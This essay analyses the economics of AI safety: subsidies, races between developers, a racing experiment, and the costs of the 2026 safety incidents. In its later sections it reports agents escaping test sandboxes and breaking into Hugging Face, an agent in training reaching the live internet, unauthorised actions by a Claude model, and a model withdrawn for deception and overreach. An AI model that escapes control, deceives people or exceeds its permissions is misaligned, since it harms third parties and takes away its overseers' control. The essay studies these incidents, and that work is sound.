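A government might want to subsidise computing for safety work only, but developers can use the same chips to improve performance. Jensen and colleagues find that a very large subsidy to one developer still makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can hardly compete and it can turn its attention to safety. A small subsidy may make a disaster more likely by encouraging the developer to race harder.

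Even subsidizing computing for the more cautious developer can raise the risk of disaster, because its rival may cut corners on safety to keep up, and the cautious developer may be unable to make up for the added danger. The subsidy more reliably reduces that risk if one developer is much more cautious than the other and only the winner's system can cause a disaster.

Redwood Research's claim about capable developers therefore seems more likely to hold for a company with a large lead than for one slightly ahead. But in the model of Jensen and colleagues, the prize does not grow with performance. A real company with no serious rivals could still earn more from a better AI model, and might spend its subsidy on that. Jensen and colleagues also checked their results by solving their model for many chosen values, but did not prove that the results hold for all values.

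### When outside work replaces company spending

Charities and universities also pay for safety research. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some of this money may achieve very little.

According to *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a company will spend on safety until another dollar brings it no more commercial benefit than a dollar spent on capabilities. Safety work protects the company's brand and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation. If a charity does some of that work for free, the company can spend the money it saves on developing capabilities faster.

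In the hypothetical example used for the return formula, the developer spends 20 on safety. If outsiders did half of that work and the developer cut its own spending to 10, the total safety work and the chance of catastrophe would stay the same, but the return would rise from 35% to 50%.

The post admits safety budgets are too small for the money saved to matter much. It also says people who care about catastrophe may do the work better than a company that wants only a good test score. The argument applies mainly to work that companies want anyway, such as training models to refuse harmful requests, and much less to ambitious research that might be useful only with far more powerful systems, or to methods for checking whether countries obey a treaty.

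Outside safety research does not always replace company research. If a university invents a method that makes a company's own safety work more effective, each dollar the company spends on that work brings a larger benefit, so it may spend more. The post gives no figures for how companies have responded to outside work, so it is hard to tell how much company research it replaces.

The post's second argument, about warning signs, is that safety effort works like a thermostat. Visible failures make companies and governments more worried, which leads to more safety work. That work prevents further visible failures, so people worry less and the effort falls again. The post cites the attack on Hugging Face as a failure that raised companies' commercial interest in safety.

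On this view, extra safety work may do no lasting good even if nobody else would have paid for it. It might even do some harm by preventing an incident that would have persuaded governments to agree on a treaty. The post therefore suggests that companies wait to use some methods of controlling AI until their systems would otherwise be able to take over the world.

This plan is risky because nobody knows exactly when a system will become that dangerous, as the post partly acknowledges. It also depends on governments responding well to a disaster. Tan expects warning shots to change the race very little. If so, the incidents would harm people without leading to the treaty.

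### Cautious developers may fall behind

Some advocates of regulation worry that safety research could eventually help a reckless company lead the field. If a new safeguard is costly and optional, cautious companies will adopt it and slow down, while reckless companies will not. The reckless ones will then attract more investment and use their better models to speed up their own research.

In another invented example, a cautious company and a reckless one are equally likely to reach AGI first, and only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is 10% if the cautious company wins and 40% if the reckless one does, so the overall risk is 25%. A new safeguard halves the cautious company's risk to 5% but slows the company down. If its chance of winning falls from 50% to 40%, the overall risk rises to 26%. The safeguard reduces the overall risk only if the cautious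 company keeps at least a 43% chance of winning.

The argument's weakest premise is that caution slows a company down. Safety tests take computing power and time, and a company may give up contracts on ethical grounds. But some safety methods make a product better, as RLHF did, and customers may prefer a supplier whose agents do not delete their files. Anthropic has a reputation for caution and was among the leading developers in 2026. The argument is more convincing for expensive safeguards against dangers that customers cannot see.

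Regulation would remove the disadvantage by making everyone adopt the safeguard. Cautious companies could also help one another. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe developers can reward each other, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, or pay to slow down unsafe ones. In several cases, rewards let safe developers move faster without giving up safety. Punishing unsafe developers can also make the race safer, but may hold back useful innovation where the danger is small.

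### A race between 172 pairs of companies, played by volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who came from 172 pairs (a few pairs had only one member analysed). Most of the others had run out of time or failed a test on the rules.

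Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and always paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

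A winner who had always chosen the unsafe option had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all the points from the race, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen it half the time had half that chance.

The table compares the expected earnings from always choosing unsafe with participants' actual choices. A player who always chose safe would expect 59 points against a rival who did the same, and about 5 against one who always chose unsafe.

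| Maximum risk | Always unsafe, against a safe rival | Always unsafe, against an unsafe rival | How often participants chose unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 49 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 12 | 7 | 56% |

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose the unsafe option less often at a 90% risk than at 60%. They found no difference, although the higher risk cut the earnings from always choosing it by three quarters. Participants' general willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, did not predict unsafe choices either. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group later, and its higher rate of unsafe choices was only just statistically significant.

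Participants responded more clearly to their rivals. The odds of a participant making an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 70%. But the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in an analysis that accounted for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to switch to unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the main analysis. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, those with larger leads chose unsafe again slightly more often. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm them.

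The results also give a rough measure of risk compensation. At each group's average rate of unsafe play, a winner faced a risk of about 33% in the 60% group and 6.4% in the 10% group. The risk in the 10% group would have been 5.6% if participants had behaved as they did in the 60% group, so riskier play offset only about 3% of the safety gain. The comparison is imperfect because the groups took part at different times and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

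Companies might lose much more of a safety gain by going faster than the game's participants did. Participants could not move faster than 1.5 steps a round, however safe the race became, whereas a developer with a better safety method might build a far more powerful system. The game also had no shared hazard, since a setback hurt only the winner. A company's managers have more time to think than someone playing for £2, and they answer to investors, customers and courts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change how competition affects safety.

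The experiment is better evidence about people than about companies. It suggests that people in a race may pay more attention to what a rival has just done than to how dangerous the race is. Every pair was competing, so the experiment cannot show how much more carefully people would behave without a rival.

Participants could also see every move their rival made, which AI companies usually cannot do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this visibility helps firms maintain a slower pace. In the experiment, it let people respond to a cautious rival by being cautious themselves, but it also let unsafe play spread from one player to the other.

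## What developers and investors did after the safety failures of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training after AI companies' agents got into computer systems they were supposed to leave alone. OpenAI also cancelled a model it had planned to sell. Other releases went ahead, and spending on AI kept growing.

### The break-in and the pauses in training

In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped the isolated systems built to contain them and broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that most of the activity came from a research model OpenAI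 did not plan to release.

The attack still held up work on future products, because other research depended on the same kind of containment. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped all work in which frontier models in its research clusters could run code or use tools connected to the internet. It then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

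In mid-August Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later, however, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, links the pause to two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had resumed most of the work under new safeguards by the start of September.

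Outsiders learned of Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's two weeks without reinforcement learning only when the companies announced them. A rival has no reason to slow down in response to a pause it doesn't know about, and each company was reacting to its own incidents, so these pauses are a poor test of whether one company's restraint spreads to another.

The next table keeps research apart from releases, because they did not always slow down together.

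| 2026 | Research | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest run on hold | OpenAI slows the release of its Astra model |
| Early September | Anthropic discloses its pause | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| Late September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna, then cancels GPT-6.1 Astra |
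| November | OpenAI keeps frontier training off the live internet | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

The late-September pause began after an agent in training, which was supposed to have no access to the live internet, reached a public chatbot on September 20. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its safety case had assumed the model could not get online. OpenAI's monitoring system detected the breach within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counts this as the second time in three months that the company had paused development.

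OpenAI said it would resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and testing the system with further simulated attacks. It restarted after adding blocks in two independent layers of its defences. By November it had also built a central control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

The condition for restarting is the most direct evidence from 2026 of how safety progress affects research speed. If OpenAI had found and tested a repair in three days, it could have resumed training about a week sooner. But safety work also caused the pause, since OpenAI might have kept training if its monitors had missed the agent.

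OpenAI now wants its research to depend on safety work. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on September 28, argues that no frontier reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. The paper concedes that such documents will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. A company following this rule would train faster if its researchers found quicker ways to produce convincing evidence of safety.

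### What the pauses cost

OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gives no total, but the hypothetical example for the return formula can show how much a delay might lower the return. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If they delayed the whole AGI project by that long and investors discount future income at 20% a year, the return in the example would fall from 35% to about 33%. A three-month delay, which the hold on the largest run might cause, would lower it to 29%.

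Permanent safeguards may cost more than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it covers, although the figure varies a lot between workloads. If half of the 80 spent on building the system in the invented case pays for computing that needs monitoring, monitoring adds 8 to the outlay and the return drops from 35% to 25%. Halving the cost of monitoring would bring the return back to about 30%. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not intend to pass the cost directly to customers, so its investors would bear it at first.

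Safety work also takes staff time. Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, before the July incidents, so the move was not a response to them.

A pause can also interrupt safety research. OpenAI's first shutdown covered any frontier model that could run code, and many safety experiments need such models. In August a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving its safety and alignment work to them first. Gan's model assumes that safety research continues while capability research stops, but OpenAI had to rebuild part of its infrastructure before it could do this.

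Pausing has these costs, but a company that refuses to pause may lose employees. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused. Several senior people had recently left, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, although Axios does not give their reasons. If Freedman is right, the pause was the kind of concession to worried staff that Redwood Research describes, and it may have cost OpenAI less than it appears. Freedman also expected market pressure to affect how long such efforts would last. Nolan similarly reports that each company was trying to look more serious about safety without slowing so much that customers left for a better model.

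### The model that OpenAI cancelled

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's new head of safety systems, said the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

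Customers would have paid for some of the behaviour that raised safety concerns about GPT-6.1. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model was supposed to be much better than GPT-6 at working without human help. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. A method that removed the unauthorised behaviour but kept the persistence would have given OpenAI a better product to sell in October.

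The cancellation is some evidence for the "halt assumption" behind Wei Dai's argument, that leaders hold back systems with serious known faults. The Pentagon's contract with xAI after the Grok scandal had been evidence against it. But OpenAI's choice was fairly easy because it had other new models to sell. It had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna in the week before the cancellation. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy demand had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, to save computing power for existing ones. A company that cannot serve all its customers loses less by holding back a model that would attract more of them. A developer whose only new model was faulty, and whose rival was ahead, would be under much more pressure to release it.

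In the newsletter *AI #195* (November 2026), Mowshowitz reports the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. If GPT-6.1 would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 10%, and its replacement came six weeks later than GPT-6.1 would have, the delay cost the company about 15% of one month's revenue. A repair ready in September would have been worth up to that much, minus the cost of serving the extra customers.

The loss grows if every model is delayed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases. If better models raise a developer's revenue by 10% every two months, a developer that always releases six weeks late earns about 7% less at any given time. Safety methods that removed the delay would let it earn that 7% for as long as its revenue kept growing that fast.

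This supports the view that safety progress raises the return, but only indirectly, because the events of 2026 were failures. To infer the effect of a breakthrough, we have to assume that OpenAI would have kept the same standards and released the repaired model on time. It might instead have raised its standards, or found that the repair made the model perform worse.

OpenAI's tests delayed revenue, at least in the short run, which we would not expect a repair to do. They found the deception, and without them the company might have sold GPT-6.1 in October. But they may also have saved OpenAI money, because an agent that deceived paying customers or exceeded its instructions on their computers could have caused a much more expensive incident.

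Better alignment would not have removed every delay. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was good enough at hacking to reach the "critical" level in its own safety rules. Even a perfectly obedient model with that ability would be dangerous if a criminal used it, so OpenAI needed ways to control who could use Astra and for what. The Trump administration was also still working out how it would review new models before release, which may have added to the uncertainty. Astra came out about a month later.

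### Spending on data centres

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, plus some unrelated items.

Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025. They plan to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, an increase of up to about 80%.

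The failures evidently did not stop the boom. They may have slowed it slightly, but nobody knows how much these companies would have spent otherwise. Spending on buildings and long leases also changes slowly in response to news. A company that ordered chips in the spring will usually take delivery in the autumn, regardless of any news in between.

Data centre owners have another reason not to react. They can rent the same chips to any developer, so if OpenAI's customers moved to Anthropic or Google, the chips would keep most of their value. Only a failure that reduced demand for AI in general would hurt the owners badly, and OpenAI's shortage of computing power in September suggests that demand was still strong.

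### What happened to OpenAI's valuation

OpenAI's valuation should be more sensitive to its failures. In mid-September, The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* described early talks with investors at a valuation of $1.2 trillion or more. The agent's escape on September 20 and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 came afterward. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation in early November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

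OpenAI had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion but settled for $1.25 trillion, about 11% less. The final figure was slightly above the minimum that investors had discussed before the September escape, which suggests that the safety failures may not explain the reduction. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, attributes the shortfall to a gap between the company's growth story and investors' appetite. The lower valuation only slightly increased the dilution of existing owners, since $11 billion buys about 0.9% of the company at $1.25 trillion, compared with 0.8% at $1.4 trillion.

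Altman had also said by mid-September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, although both it and Anthropic had reportedly been preparing to do so. The failures may have influenced that decision, but OpenAI also had less need to go public soon because it could raise $11 billion privately.

It is hard to find a funding round, share price or insurance contract that clearly changed because of safety news in 2026. This is weak evidence of indifference, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when the summer's incidents came to light, so there were no daily prices to compare. Even daily prices might not have separated the effects of news that came close together. OpenAI, for example, confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 the day before it signed a safety accord at the White House.

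Even a clear change in price could be misleading, because a safety failure can be both good and bad news for investors. Agents that break into another company's systems are dangerous but also very capable. Suppose that, in the invented case, investors conclude from the attack that the chance of catastrophe is 15% instead of 10%, and that AGI is worth 6% more than they had thought. The two changes cancel out, leaving the expected return at 35%.

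If investors did ignore the failures, they might ignore a safety breakthrough too. A method that halved the chance of catastrophe would raise the return in the formula, but it would not attract more money from investors who had never counted that danger. They would respond only if the method let a company release a model sooner, run it more cheaply or sell it to new customers.

Regulators have worried more about the debt behind the boom. Reuters reports in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. In its Financial Stability Report, the Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It said share prices still looked stretched on some measures despite recent falls, and depended on AI delivering the expected profits. Investors had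 debt and profits to worry about when prices fell, so the falls are not good evidence that they were reacting to safety failures.

Debt makes a safety delay more expensive. Suppose a developer borrows the full 100 it needs for a project at 10% annual interest and expects the project to return 135. If the money arrives after one year, the developer repays 110 and keeps 25. If an unsolved safety problem delays the money by another year, the developer repays 121 and keeps 14. An indebted developer would therefore pay more for a quick repair, but would also be more tempted to release a faulty model on schedule.

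### The White House Accord and the California lawsuit

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. According to Gan, the accord has four layers of control: each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team make sure those controls work, use an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties or limit on the speed of development.

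The accord could affect the return by changing what customers believe. Independent audits might lead a hospital or a bank to use a model for more of its work, which would raise the share of permitted uses. But the accord does not require companies to publish the results, and a hospital learns little from an audit it cannot read. A company with a good result has a reason to publish it anyway, and if several did, customers might start to wonder about the results of those that did not.

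The signatories also plan to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan notes that this may raise antitrust concerns, even though the standards cover safety controls, not prices or speed. According to the accord, governments may later turn its steps into law. Until they do, a developer that finds an audit too expensive or embarrassing can drop it and lose only some of its reputation.

Courts can impose costs on a company against its will. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The suit came after the funding round, so the $1.25 trillion valuation reflects at most investors' suspicion that such a suit might come.

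Damages alone would have to be very large to matter to investors, since a $1 billion penalty is less than 0.1% of that valuation. Limits on how OpenAI trains its models could cost it far more, because a court order that delayed the whole project by a year would cut the return in the hypothetical case to 12.5%.

The lawsuit could also change which safety methods are optional. When courts decide whether a company was careless, they often consider which precautions were available and what others in the industry do. OpenAI has shown that a developer can train frontier models without live internet access and cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If a competitor without those safeguards suffers a similar break-in, it will have a harder time arguing that nobody could have prevented the break-in.
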